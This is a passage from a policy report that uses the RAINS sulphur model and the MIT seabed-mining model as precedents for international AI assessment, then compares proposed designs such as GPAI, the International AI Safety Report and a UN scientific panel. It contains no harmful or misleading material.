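An invented example shows why the answer can be surprising. Countries A and B each emit 300,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. The wind carries 20 per cent of A's emissions and 5 per cent of B's to a lake district, which therefore receives 75,000 tonnes a year. This has to fall by 10,000 tonnes. Cutting emissions costs €600 a tonne in A and €200 a tonne in B.

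Sparing the lakes one tonne costs €3,000 if A makes the cuts and €4,000 if B does. B can remove each tonne for a third of the price, but it has to remove 20 tonnes to achieve what A achieves by removing five.

| Plan | Cut in A (tonnes) | Cut in B (tonnes) | A pays | B pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut only in A | 50,000 | 0 | €30m | €0 | €30m |
| Equal cuts | 40,000 | 40,000 | €24m | €8m | €32m |
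| Cut only in B | 0 | 200,000 | €0 | €40m | €40m |

The cheapest plan saves €2 million compared with equal cuts, but it costs A €6 million more. A would presumably refuse it unless B contributed. Any payment from B to A between €6 million and €8 million would leave both countries better off than under equal cuts. With a payment of €7 million, for example, A would end up paying €23 million and B €7 million.

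This reasoning assumes that equal cuts are the fair starting point, but nothing in the model supports that assumption. If the lakes are in B, A's government may argue that B should pay to protect its own lakes, and B's government may reply that polluters should pay for the damage they cause. The calculation identifies the cheapest plan, but the two governments still have to agree on who pays for it.

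The example also shows why governments care about the inputs. If A's officials could persuade the modellers that their cuts cost more than €800 a tonne, the model's cheapest plan would move every cut to B. B's officials would have a reason to understate how much of their sulphur reaches the lakes. With real cost curves the result changes less abruptly, because each further tonne cut in a country tends to cost more and the cheapest plan usually spreads the cuts across countries, but governments still have an incentive to distort the figures.

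#### How far the 1994 protocol followed the model

IIASA presented 11 scenarios to the convention's modelling group in June 1992. Governments signed the second sulphur protocol in Oslo two years later (United Nations, *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*, 1994). Its long-term aim is to bring sulphur deposition below critical loads as far as possible without excessive cost.

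For the nearer term, the protocol refers to a calculation aimed at closing at least 60 per cent of the gap between sulphur deposition in 1990 and the critical load, which is the amount an area can tolerate. If a grid square received two grams of sulphur per square metre in 1990 and could tolerate one, the gap was one gram, and closing 60 per cent of it would reduce deposition to 1.4 grams. The modellers looked for the cheapest set of national cuts that would do this across Europe.

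The ceilings that governments accepted differed widely, as these examples from the protocol show.

| Country | Emissions in 1980 (thousand tonnes) | Cut by 2000 | Cut by 2005 | Cut by 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 7,494 | 83% | 87% | – |
| United Kingdom | 4,898 | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Poland | 4,100 | 37% | 47% | 66% |
| Sweden | 507 | 80% | – | – |

Greece's ceiling for 2000 was 595,000 tonnes, nearly 50% more than it emitted in 1980. According to Førsund, the agreement was the first international one to set significantly different cuts in a pollutant for different countries, and he attributes the differences to the least-cost principle and the use of critical loads.

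The agreed ceilings did not all match the computer model's results, however. The United Nations protocol requires any country whose ceilings fall short of its calculated allocation to "make every effort" to accept revised ones, a clause that would have been unnecessary if all the ceilings had matched. The protocol does not list the calculated allocations beside the ceilings, so it does not show which governments negotiated weaker limits or by how much. The later deadlines for Britain and Poland look like one form of concession, and the preamble acknowledges the heavy burden on countries moving to market economies.

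The protocol also contains rules that a pure least-cost calculation would not produce. For example, every large new combustion plant has to meet emission limits, even if most of its sulphur falls where it does little harm. The ceilings are binding, but the map of critical loads is only a recommendation.

IIASA's *The RAINS Model* goes further than Førsund and maintains that governments could not have negotiated the 1999 agreement on several pollutants without a model of this kind. IIASA built RAINS and has an interest in that conclusion, and the 1985 protocol shows that governments can agree to cut sulphur without one. But that protocol set the same percentage cut for every country. It is much harder to see how some 30 governments could have agreed on different ceilings, related to the damage each country causes, without some common calculation. The treaty was also not the only reason emissions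 fell, since the restructuring of industry in eastern Europe was likely to reduce them anyway.

*Integrated assessment models as a basis for air pollution negotiations* (Hordijk, 1995) distinguishes the process of integrated assessment from the model as a tool. The equations in the RAINS model are fairly simple. Governments and scientists spent years agreeing on energy projections, costs and critical loads, and that work was probably at least as important as the equations, because by the time diplomats discussed emission ceilings, they were no longer arguing about whose sulphur was falling where.

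### The seabed-mining model

The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea began in 1973 with about 150 countries. One of its subjects was nodules, lumps of ore containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese that lie on the deep ocean floor beyond any country's waters. Delegates planned an International Seabed Authority to manage mining on behalf of all countries, and had to decide what mining companies would pay it.

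Developing countries wanted large payments because most had no means of mining the nodules themselves. Industrialised countries, whose companies expected to do the mining, warned that high payments would make it unprofitable. Nobody had yet mined the nodules commercially, and the existing estimates came largely from companies and were too aggregated for outsiders to check.

A team led by J. D. Nyhart at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a cost model of seabed mining in 1978, with money from a US government programme. A user entered more than 150 assumptions about research, ships, processing plants, running costs, metal prices and taxes, and the computer calculated the return on the investment. The team had not designed the model for the conference. Tommy Koh, Singapore's ambassador to the UN, chaired the group negotiating the payments, and his financial experts adopted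 the MIT model because they could not make progress without an agreed set of assumptions.

In the first result for the basic case, a mine earned about 18 per cent a year. That was too high to support the industrialised countries' claim that their companies could not afford the proposed fees, and too low to support developing countries' hopes of vast revenues.

#### Which proposals changed

The MIT team explained the model to delegates at an informal seminar that Quaker and Methodist groups organised on neutral ground. Norway's delegate asked them to test his country's proposal. Under several plausible assumptions, the proposal would have reduced profits to a level that Norway itself would have found unacceptable. India's delegate then asked about the Indian proposal, and the team showed that it would reduce profits by at least as much. Both countries modified their proposals.

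In a chapter of Nyhart (1985), *Coastal Zone and Continental Shelf Conflict Resolution*, team member Lance Antrim describes how the delegations' positions later changed. Delegations made more than a dozen significant proposals between 1977 and 1979, and the earliest differed widely. Industrialised countries began to make concessions in early 1978. By the end of that year, Koh and Jens Evensen of Norway had drafted proposals that reduced profits much less than India's earlier proposals but still gave the Authority more money than the industrialised countries had offered.

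In 1979 the US delegation used the model to run 14 scenarios of the terms then under discussion. The results showed that the payments would weigh more heavily on barely profitable mines than on very profitable ones. The United States proposed reversing this, so that payments would rise with profits. A separate analysis showed that a new Norwegian proposal already did this in part.

Koh's staff then tested scores of compromises on a smaller version of the model, which ran on an Apple II computer. The final terms included a $500,000 application fee, a royalty of 2 per cent on metal sales, later rising to 4 per cent, and a share of mining profits. The Authority's share ranged from 35 to 70 per cent, depending on how profitable the mine was and whether investors had recovered their money with interest.

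A sliding scale suited both camps because they disagreed about how profitable mining would be. Delegates who expected poor returns could accept a high rate on large profits because they thought companies would seldom have to pay it, while those who expected large profits could accept low payments from struggling mines because they thought few mines would struggle. In the final test runs, an expensive mine with modest revenues paid the Authority $429 million over its life, and its annual return fell from 9.8 to 8.6 per cent. A cheaper mine with rising metal prices paid almost $2 billion, and its return fell from 26.6 to 23.9 per cent.

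These terms remained unchanged for the last three years of the conference. The United States later listed many objections to the convention, which it did not sign, but the payments were not among them.

#### Why delegates trusted it, and who objected

According to Antrim, chance played some part in the model's selection, but delegates also had good reasons to rely on it. They had no other detailed source. The modellers based most of their estimates on the known costs of existing equipment, published their assumptions and put them through technical review. Any delegation could change the assumptions or ask for a test of its own idea, and the modellers answered questions from all sides.

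Some of the modellers had joined the US delegation, which could easily have destroyed this trust. They agreed with the delegation in advance that the results of Koh's tests would go only to Koh's group. They distributed their analysis of the Norwegian proposal in their own names and offered no interpretation.

*The computer as mediator* (Sebenius, 1982) examines four negotiations in which analysts used models. Sebenius, who with Antrim wrote one of the analyses of Norway's proposal, argues that a model can partly fill the role of a human mediator if the parties regard it as independent and credible. It can help them learn, find gains for both sides, and be "convinced" without "conceding" to an opponent. A delegate who changed position because of a calculation could tell his government that he had learned something about mining costs, which was less embarrassing than admitting that India or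 the United States had won the argument.

Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the conference's committee on the seabed, complained in 1978 that models based on fictitious data had reduced delegates to "mere spectators". His complaint was partly justified, since most delegations could not build a competing model. Antrim and Sebenius were both there, which makes their accounts valuable but also means that neither is a neutral judge of how well the exercise worked. Governments on both sides left the terms alone when they had opportunities to reopen them, which gives the two accounts some support.

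Commercial mining has still not begun under the Authority, and countries have had to negotiate payments again. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023), an MIT specialist took part in these talks in November 2023, when some delegates called the modelling theoretical and others wanted it to include environmental costs. DSM Observer, a publication about deep-sea mining, reports concern that the newer MIT model assumes a cobalt price close to that of the 2018 boom. Negotiations on the mining regulations were unfinished in March 2026 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary of the Thirty-first Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority*, 2026). The original model's reputation evidently did not settle arguments about the newer model's assumptions.

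### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

*Negotiation as Discovery and Design* (Samarasan, 1990) draws three requirements from earlier research: all parties must accept the use of a model, understand it at some level, and feel that the process belongs to them. Otherwise, each side may bring its own model and use it to confuse or bully the others, which two earlier writers called "the battle of the printout". The sulphur and seabed cases largely met these requirements because they involved measurable quantities, data the parties accepted, and modellers they trusted.

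#### Measurable quantities

Sulphur can be measured in tonnes and mining costs in dollars. Some important facts about AI can also be measured, including the number of chips, electricity use and spending on data centres, and the UN panel has reported countries' shares of computing power. Harm from AI is much harder to measure. Experts have no equivalent of a critical load, a level of AI capability or use below which they agree that no significant harm occurs. They also cannot estimate what fraction of the risk from a system released in one country falls on another, whereas the RAINS team could do this for sulphur. Acid damage builds up with deposition, but the amount of AI use may be a poor guide to harm, because a single misuse might do more harm than millions of ordinary uses.

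An AI version of RAINS, which would calculate how much each country should restrain its AI industry, is therefore not feasible at present. An AI version of the seabed model is more plausible. If governments considered charging large AI data centres to pay for computing power in poorer countries, modellers could calculate how much different charges would raise, and cost the owners, under slow and fast industry growth. Governments that disagreed about how fast the industry would grow might then accept a charge that rose with profits, for the same reasons the delegates did in 1979.

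#### Data that every government accepts

RAINS relied on figures from governments with an interest in the result, but others could check many of those figures. Monitoring stations in neighbouring countries measured the sulphur that arrived. UNECE reports that national experts compared their own energy scenarios and cost curves with IIASA's for the talks after 1994.

Companies hold much of the relevant information about AI, and some of it is secret for commercial or military reasons. A government cannot learn what a foreign company has trained from measurements taken within its own borders. It can estimate the size of data centres from chip sales and electricity supplies, but it can infer little from those figures about what the systems can do or how often they fail. This problem is easier to solve politically than the lack of a unit for harm, because governments could require companies to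 disclose more, though they would still have to agree on who checked the disclosures.

#### A host that opponents trust

IIASA notes that it had members from both sides of the Cold War and served the convention long enough to become its official centre for this kind of modelling. A similar institute for AI would need the United States and China as members, along with countries that mostly use systems built elsewhere. But the seabed case suggests that formal neutrality matters less than it seems to. Delegates from developing countries used the MIT model, which an American university developed with American public money, because they could inspect it, change it and test proposals on it.

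That precedent has limits for AI. Nobody was mining the seabed commercially in 1978, so the modellers were not judging an established industry. Leading AI companies, by contrast, already have a lot of money at stake in any estimate of risk, and they employ many of the experts who could make one.

*A Preliminary Analysis of the Uses of Scientific Models in Dispute Prevention* (Nyhart and Dauer, 1986) compares models that the parties adopt ready-made with models that they build together. A ready-made model, like MIT's, saves time and gives clear answers, but it can hide its assumptions and exclude solutions that its builders did not think of. Parties who build a model together are more likely to reveal what they care about and stand by the result, although people who were left out may reject it. RAINS was between the two, since IIASA wrote the equations and governments supplied much of the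 data. Joint building is probably worth the delay for AI, because many governments suspect that a few rich countries are defining the problem.

#### Agreement on what the model is for

European governments had already agreed to reduce acid rain, and most delegates to the Law of the Sea conference already wanted some kind of seabed mining to go ahead, before anyone ran the decisive calculations. Nyhart and Dauer add that walking away from the conference was unattractive because the mining terms were part of a much larger negotiation. Sebenius warns that models may be irrelevant where negotiators' basic values or ideologies clash.

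Governments have no comparable shared goal for AI as a whole. Someone has to set the goal of a least-cost calculation, and a government that wants faster access to AI would set a different one from a government that fears losing control of it. A model could help with narrower questions on which governments already share a goal, such as how to pay for computing centres. Joint scenario exercises may be more useful for the wider disagreement, because officials can examine a possible future together without first agreeing on a target or a unit for measuring harm.

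## What designs have been proposed and tried for AI?

Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, seven years before the UN General Assembly created one. Researchers, technology executives and UN advisers have since proposed several other designs. A group of governments also commissioned a scientific report on AI safety, which is now in its second edition. The designers disagree mainly about how much control governments should have over the text of the reports. Most of them focused on evidence and said little about comparing national plans.

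### The International Panel on AI

Just before the 2018 summit of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, Canada and France called for an international study group that would become a global point of reference for AI research and good practice (Government of Canada, *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). They also wanted countries to get better at anticipating AI's effects. That December, they announced plans for an International Panel on AI. *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (Simonite, 2020) describes the panel as modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

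Under the mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel would write reports and assessments when its members asked for them. It would also share "foresight", follow existing AI work by countries and international organisations, and look for gaps. Its subjects ranged from technical progress and economic change to human rights and geopolitics. The mandate therefore covered evidence, national policies and possible futures, at least in outline, but it did not specify how the panel would study the future or who would approve its reports. Global Government Forum's *French and Canadians to launch global panel on ethical AI* reports that the founders also planned a steering committee, a secretariat, working groups and a yearly conference of experts, and hoped to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz in August 2019.

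Countries that wanted to join would have had to accept a list of values. The draft list in the Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) included democratic institutions, the free market, freedom of the press and space for civil society. Any UN member can join the IPCC without signing anything similar. China's government could hardly have accepted the list, so the panel would probably have been a body for democracies even if the whole G7 had supported it.

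According to WIRED, the White House regarded the panel as unnecessary bureaucracy and feared that excessive caution would hold back AI development. France said in May 2019 that the six G7 members other than the United States were interested, along with the EU, India and New Zealand. At Biarritz, however, the G7 leaders agreed only to "continue to explore ways" of sharing research results, as quoted in the G7 Research Group's *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (2020). *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) described the outcome as a rejection and noted that the negotiations had moved to the OECD.

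By then the founders had renamed the project the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020) reports that it started work on 28 May 2020 with the United States as a member. Michael Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, said the country had changed its mind because of China. In Inquirer Technology's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020), he accused China of "twisting technology" in ways that threatened civil liberties, and Chinese companies of trying to shape UN standards on facial recognition.

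GPAI eventually had 28 member countries and the EU, and its experts researched a range of AI issues. The OECD had absorbed it by August 2024, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). The merger brought some countries outside the OECD into the OECD's work on AI. India chaired GPAI at the time.

The partnership produced useful reports on particular subjects, but it never became the common reference that Canada and France had described. When governments wanted an account of the risks of advanced AI in 2023, they commissioned a new one. The 2018 mandate had promised assessments at members' request, but the partnership's work became less closely tied to governments' own questions. The mandate had also listed geopolitics as a subject for the panel to study, but by 2020 the partnership's most powerful member was joining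 in order to compete with China. A forum of that kind can compare the plans of friendly governments but not those of rivals, which is the comparison that matters most for rivalry over AI.

### Two designs from 2023

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 revived interest in a scientific panel. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four possible institutions: one to set safety standards, one to widen access to AI, one to carry out safety research, and a Commission on Frontier AI. Governments would create the commission so that experts could assess the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks. They might study how AI could help poorer countries develop, how regulation affects innovation, who receives the benefits, and which abilities have both civilian and dangerous uses.

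Ho and colleagues argued that governments may need to act together before some risks materialise, and that this is difficult without a widely accepted account, or even a map, of the ways AI might develop. This is close to an argument for shared scenarios, but the proposal contains no method for building them.

According to the proposal, the Commission would have far less research on the risks of advanced AI to draw on than the IPCC has on climate change. A recent IPCC assessment involved 234 scientists from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. The Commission would therefore have to encourage new work by organising conferences and publishing research agendas. It could also start with a shared set of concepts, as the biodiversity body IPBES did, so that researchers from different fields could combine their results.

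Ho and colleagues wanted broad geographic representation in the decision-making bodies and mostly scientists in the working groups. They suggested IPCC-style line-by-line approval if legitimacy was the main concern. But they warned that governments would be nominating the experts, and that AI had no discipline as established as climate science to resist political pressure. They concluded that a Commission with broad political representation might fail to build a consensus, and that less formal advisory panels might suit such a fast-moving technology better. One of Ho's co-authors, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was leading a less formal effort within months.

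Technology executives proposed a different body that October, two weeks before the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called for an International Panel on AI Safety in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman and Schmidt, 2023). The panel would report regularly on which AI models exist, what they can do, who is using them and how they might develop over the next three years. Computer scientists would staff and lead it instead of diplomats and political appointees, and it would do no primary research and make no policy proposals.

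Eight days later, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a list of design principles in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. They wanted the panel to keep to safety and security, and to protect companies' intellectual property so that companies would feel able to share detailed information. The panel would do no research, but it would help to produce measures of progress where the field had not agreed on any. Those two principles are hard to reconcile, because designing a good test of an AI system is research.

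Suleyman and Schmidt presented their panel as working like the IPCC, but they left out governments' role in setting outlines and approving summaries. A panel without those steps could work much faster, although its findings would not have governments' approval. Its narrow subject would also offer little to governments that put capacity-building first. Suleyman and colleagues left funding, international support and organisational structure for later discussion, which postponed most of the political problems.

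Heads of AI companies have a conflict of interest when they help design the body that will assess AI. But companies had most of the information, and in 2023 few governments could have compelled them to share it. Offering confidentiality may have been the only quick way to get it, though this would also give companies some influence over what outsiders could see.

Others rejected the IPCC model altogether. *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group in Washington, describes the IPCC's reports as "supposedly authoritative". Readers who distrust the IPCC will not want a similar body for AI, however well its designers write its rules.

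### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley Park chose a lighter design than either of these. In November 2023 the UK, with the support of 28 countries and the EU, commissioned a report on the state of the science and asked Bengio to lead it. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026, shortly before a summit in India.

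A team of more than 30 people writes the report under the chair, two lead writers and the chapter leaders. Specialists outside the team review early drafts of the sections. The team then combines the sections into a single draft and sends it to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and a group of companies and civil society organisations. The industry reviewers in 2026 included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers consider all the comments and incorporate those they think appropriate.

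Over 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues state that the advisory panel had members from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU, but it gave only technical feedback. The independent writers had full discretion over the content, and the chair had final responsibility. The report makes no specific policy recommendations.

This arrangement gives the writers more power than governments, the reverse of the IPCC. A delegation can hold up approval of an IPCC sentence it dislikes, but a panel member who dislikes a sentence in the Safety Report can only try to persuade the writers. When the Irish representative recorded a brief dissent during work on the interim version, objecting that the tone was "excessively negative", the writers published anyway. Governments could not have removed a chart of countries' AI capacity from this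 report the way they removed the income groups in Berlin.

The disadvantage is that governments have not accepted the findings as their own. According to a disclaimer in the 2026 edition, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it or of any individual writer. A minister who nominated a panel member can therefore ignore or contradict the report without breaking a commitment.

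Pouget and colleagues identified other limits in 2024. The UK had set the procedures alone, and only a few dozen countries, most of them rich, took part. The report covered the risks of general-purpose AI but not its benefits, and it left out systems such as facial recognition that already affected many people. It relied on published sources and had no way to use secret company data or comments from the public. Some of these limits remain. The 2026 panel includes Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and the Philippines, but most governments still have no member. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, supply the secretariat.

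The second edition of the report is narrower, concentrating on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. It leaves bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition also covered, to other assessments, including the UN panel's. This division of labour is sensible, but it makes the report less relevant to governments whose main concern is access to AI. The second edition does include more about the future, using scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute.

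#### Which governments backed the 2026 edition

The nominating governments also included China, India, Brazil, France, Germany, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the UK. Nominating an expert is a weak form of support because it does not commit a government to the conclusions. British and Indian ministers went a little further by writing forewords. India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, used his foreword to link safety to fair access to computing power and data.

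The United States is not on the list, although it supported the first edition. Bengio said that American officials commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to sign the final version. They gave no public reason, but the decision fits the administration's general position. In September 2025, Kratsios, by then director of the White House's science office, told a UN debate that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" (Axios, 2025). In February 2026, according to AFP, he argued that focusing policy on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

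The first objection hardly applies to the Safety Report, which controls nothing. The second is more relevant, because a report that covers only risks may well encourage governments to think mainly about risks. The absence of the United States did not stop publication, and American researchers and companies still contributed. But the US government, which has the most influence over leading AI companies, is under even less pressure than other governments to respond to the findings.

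### Proposals for a more permanent arrangement

The Safety Report began with a mandate of only one year, and people soon started to discuss what should follow it. The UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts appointed by the Secretary-General, recommended an international scientific panel in its interim report. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, proposed that the panel's experts volunteer and serve in a personal capacity. They would publish a yearly review of AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, and shorter reports on new issues and on uses of AI for development. Governments would discuss policy in a separate dialogue. The proposed panel would cover more than safety and have looser ties to governments than the IPCC has. This proposal became the starting point for the UN panel.

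#### Two reports instead of one

Pouget and colleagues drew on a private expert workshop in July 2024 to argue that no single process could do everything governments wanted. A report that covers every country's concerns would be too broad and slow to keep up with advanced AI, which requires a narrow, quick report that uses evidence that has not been peer reviewed. Involving officials in the drafting would make governments more likely to accept the report but could dilute its findings, as at the IPCC.

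They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce the first over several years, with governments and scientists working together much as they do in the IPCC. It would cover benefits as well as risks and divide the subjects among working groups. An international group of academics would write the second at least once a year and cover only risks from advanced AI. Governments might endorse the second report's questions but would not edit its answers. Pouget and colleagues assigned forecasts and scenarios to this report because they expected governments to politicise them.

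The second report would need a permanent host. The proposal rates three candidates.

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Resistance to political disputes | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

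The safety institutes had technical staff and contacts with companies, but they belonged to a small group of friendly countries. The OECD had long experience producing yearly expert reports, but it had a reputation as a club of rich nations. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was the most inclusive, but its funding often comes project by project. These ratings date from 2024, and the safety institutes' "strong" rating for resistance to political disputes looks optimistic given later American policy.

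Pouget and colleagues suggested that trusted intermediaries could collect companies' test results and usage figures, remove or combine the sensitive parts, and pass the rest to scientists. They did not work out the details. An intermediary would help with confidentiality, but scientists would still need a way to find out what a company had withheld.

The UN began with a panel of independent experts rather than the IPCC-style report in this plan. As a result, governments now have two assessments, both controlled by scientists, and do not approve the text of either.

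#### A conference that builds agreement

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposed that NeurIPS, the leading annual conference of AI researchers, should work on forming consensus. He distinguished this from summarising evidence, which the Safety Report does. The Safety Report can also record existing agreement, but forming consensus requires bringing together researchers who disagree and finding out whether argument and better evidence can change their minds. He thought nobody was doing this for AI policy, although he was writing before the UN panel took shape.

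More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2024, so the conference can reach far more researchers than any government panel. Bommasani suggests starting with cheap trials. A standing working group could continue discussions between conferences, and a special track could attract papers that compare conflicting evidence. The conference could also hold debates on disputed questions and survey researchers before and after to measure how much they agree.

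One of his examples concerns the computing power used to train a model. An American executive order under President Biden required developers to report safety tests on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Some researchers consider such thresholds useful, others think they are poor predictors of risk, and others would use them only alongside other measures. Researchers could at least agree on how accurate each measure is and how well it predicts danger, while governments would still decide how much testing to require.

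A conference seems well suited to questions of that kind. It is less suited to questions about employment, inequality or relations between states, on which AI researchers have no special authority. NeurIPS also depends heavily on industry funding, though Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this problem. Governments would have no part in choosing the questions, so the answers might be in a form they could not use.

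He also reports a criticism of the IPCC that applies to any search for consensus. Experts agree more easily on expected outcomes than on extreme ones, so a consensus text may play down the worst possibilities. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a panel that published only what all its members accepted could leave out the subject on which governments most need to know the range of opinion.

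### How the designs compare

The designs differ considerably in how they divide authority between scientists and governments.

| Design | Who commissions | Who writes | Who approves | Who pays | Possible futures | National plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Panel on AI (2018) | Members, on request | Experts and others in working groups | Not stated | Not stated | "Foresight", without a method | Follows national work to find gaps |
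| Commission on Frontier AI (2023) | Governments | Experts | Possibly governments, line by line | Not stated | Account of AI's likely paths | Effects of regulation |
| International Panel on AI Safety (2023) | Not settled | Computer scientists | No government approval | Not settled | Forecasts of capabilities | Follows policy measures |
| UN advisory body's panel (2024) | UN | Experts in a personal capacity | Not stated | Experts volunteer | No scenario exercise | Separate policy dialogue |
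| Two reports: UN (2024) | Governments | Scientists with officials | Governments | Member states | Left to the other report | No comparison |
| Two reports: independent (2024) | Host organisation | Academics | Academics | Host, long term | Forecasts and scenarios | No comparison |
| NeurIPS (2025) | Conference | Researchers | Researchers | Not stated | No | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments at Bletchley | Independent experts | Chair and writers | UK and Mila supply staff | Uses others' scenarios | No comparison |

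Few of the designers decided who would pay. The IPCC's budget dispute showed that this question is important. A body that relies on one government faces a different risk, because a change of minister in London could end the Safety Report's secretariat.

The last two columns show a larger gap. Several designs include statements about the future, but experts would write them and governments would read them. None of the designs would have officials from different countries test their plans against the same scenarios. The 2018 mandate came closest to including national plans, but later designs mostly dropped that part.

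### One central body or several?

Cihon and colleagues examined whether countries should manage AI through one institution or many. They drew on the history of trade and environmental treaties and considered regulation as much as science, so some of their arguments apply better than others to an assessment body.

One reason to prefer a single body is that it can have more authority. The World Trade Organization is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. A scientific body has no such legal power, but a single recognised report would make it harder for governments to choose whichever assessment suited them. Bommasani similarly argues that several groups working separately could fragment consensus.

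Separate institutions can also work against each other. From 1987 the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged the replacement of the chemicals it was phasing out with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments took nearly three decades to agree on a correction. AI policy already has many separate venues. Brookings lists work by the G7, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Council of Europe, standards organisations, the safety institutes and the UN. Small countries must choose among these venues because, unlike large countries, they can't send experts to all of them, and each additional report adds to the workload of already overworked officials.

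The main arguments against a single body concern speed and failure. Cihon and colleagues note that 19 countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts in 1947, while 125 parties took 91 months in the round that began in 1986. The later talks covered more than tariffs, so the number of countries does not explain the whole difference. A central institution is also a convenient target for lobbying, and if it fails, so does everything it was responsible for. Worse, a weak institution that survives may block a better one.

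Experience since 2018 supports this concern. One government's opposition kept the International Panel on AI from starting on time in 2019, and the IPCC's members are still deadlocked over their timetable. The Safety Report lost its most important supporter but still appeared on schedule, because no government had a veto.

Even so, several reports are useful only if they are reasonably independent. Pouget and colleagues suggest that the UN could formally request the independent report each year and that the two teams could share advisers, experts or staff. Some sharing would prevent duplication, but if the same people read the same papers for both reports, governments would learn little more from their agreement than from one report. Pouget and colleagues also warn against making either publication wait for the other. They point to the Stern Review, a 2006 British study of the economics of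 climate change, which influenced the UN's work without any formal tie to it.

For evidence on frontier AI, the case for several bodies is stronger. Mistakes are likely in such a new field, and a second team gives governments some chance of noticing them. Comparing national plans, however, needs one forum where all the main governments take part, even if its scientific evidence comes from elsewhere. If the United States and its allies discuss their plans in one forum while China discusses its plans in another, nobody can examine how the plans affect each other. A single forum is likely to have modest ambitions, since Cihon and colleagues found that agreements with wide membership tend to have weaker commitments. This is a fairly small drawback for an exercise in which governments only explain and test their plans.

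Pouget and colleagues would choose the UN if only one process were possible. But Cihon and colleagues thought that locking in a badly designed central institution could be worse than continuing with many institutions.

### The OECD's database of national policies

The OECD already collects the national AI plans that such a forum would compare. It adopted a set of AI principles in 2019, and its policy observatory tracks how countries put them into practice. The observatory's database, the Policy Navigator, covers many more countries than the OECD's 38 members.

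Analysts describe each initiative, such as a national strategy, a law or a funding programme, in a common format. Readers can look up what one country has done or find similar policies across countries. An official drafting rules on AI in hospitals can find out who has already written some and ask them how it went. This is especially valuable for a small ministry without its own researchers.

A count of entries is still a poor measure of effort. The EU's AI Act and a grant for training teachers can each be one entry, although the Act regulates a whole market and the grant may reach a few hundred people. A country with 40 entries may be more active than a country with 20, or its officials may report to the OECD more diligently. The existence of a policy also does not show whether the government spent the money or enforced the law. Governments can correct errors in their entries, but they have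 little reason to report that a programme failed.

The list also leaves out the assumptions behind a plan. Suppose two neighbouring countries each have an entry for a national computing centre. The first expects AI to improve slowly and plans to rent spare capacity to its neighbour. The second expects AI to do most office work within five years and wants its own centre so that it will never depend on foreign suppliers. The two entries would look alike, even though the first country is counting on a customer that intends to become self-sufficient.

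A database of national AI strategies also can't show how governments would react to one another. If one country heard that its neighbour might restrict chip exports in a shortage, it might start buying early and help to cause the shortage. Neither government's strategy would describe that sequence, so the database would not include it. Analysts would have to ask officials what they expect AI to be able to do, what would make them change course, and which foreign decisions would damage their plans. Officials will probably answer the first question more freely than the last.

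## How do the UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI work?

In July 2026, officials from more than 160 countries met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue, where the UN panel presented its first report. Both bodies are based on the same four-page resolution. It makes scientists responsible for the evidence and gives governments up to two days a year to discuss it, but it doesn't assign anyone to compare national plans.

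### The twelve clauses of resolution 79/325

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. This fulfilled a promise in the Global Digital Compact, member states' 2024 agreement on digital cooperation.

The preamble of the UN General Assembly resolution limits both bodies to non-military AI. In a June draft, this limit applied only to the resolution itself, which might have left the panel free to study military uses later. The 17 July draft extended the limit to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue, and the final text kept that wording.

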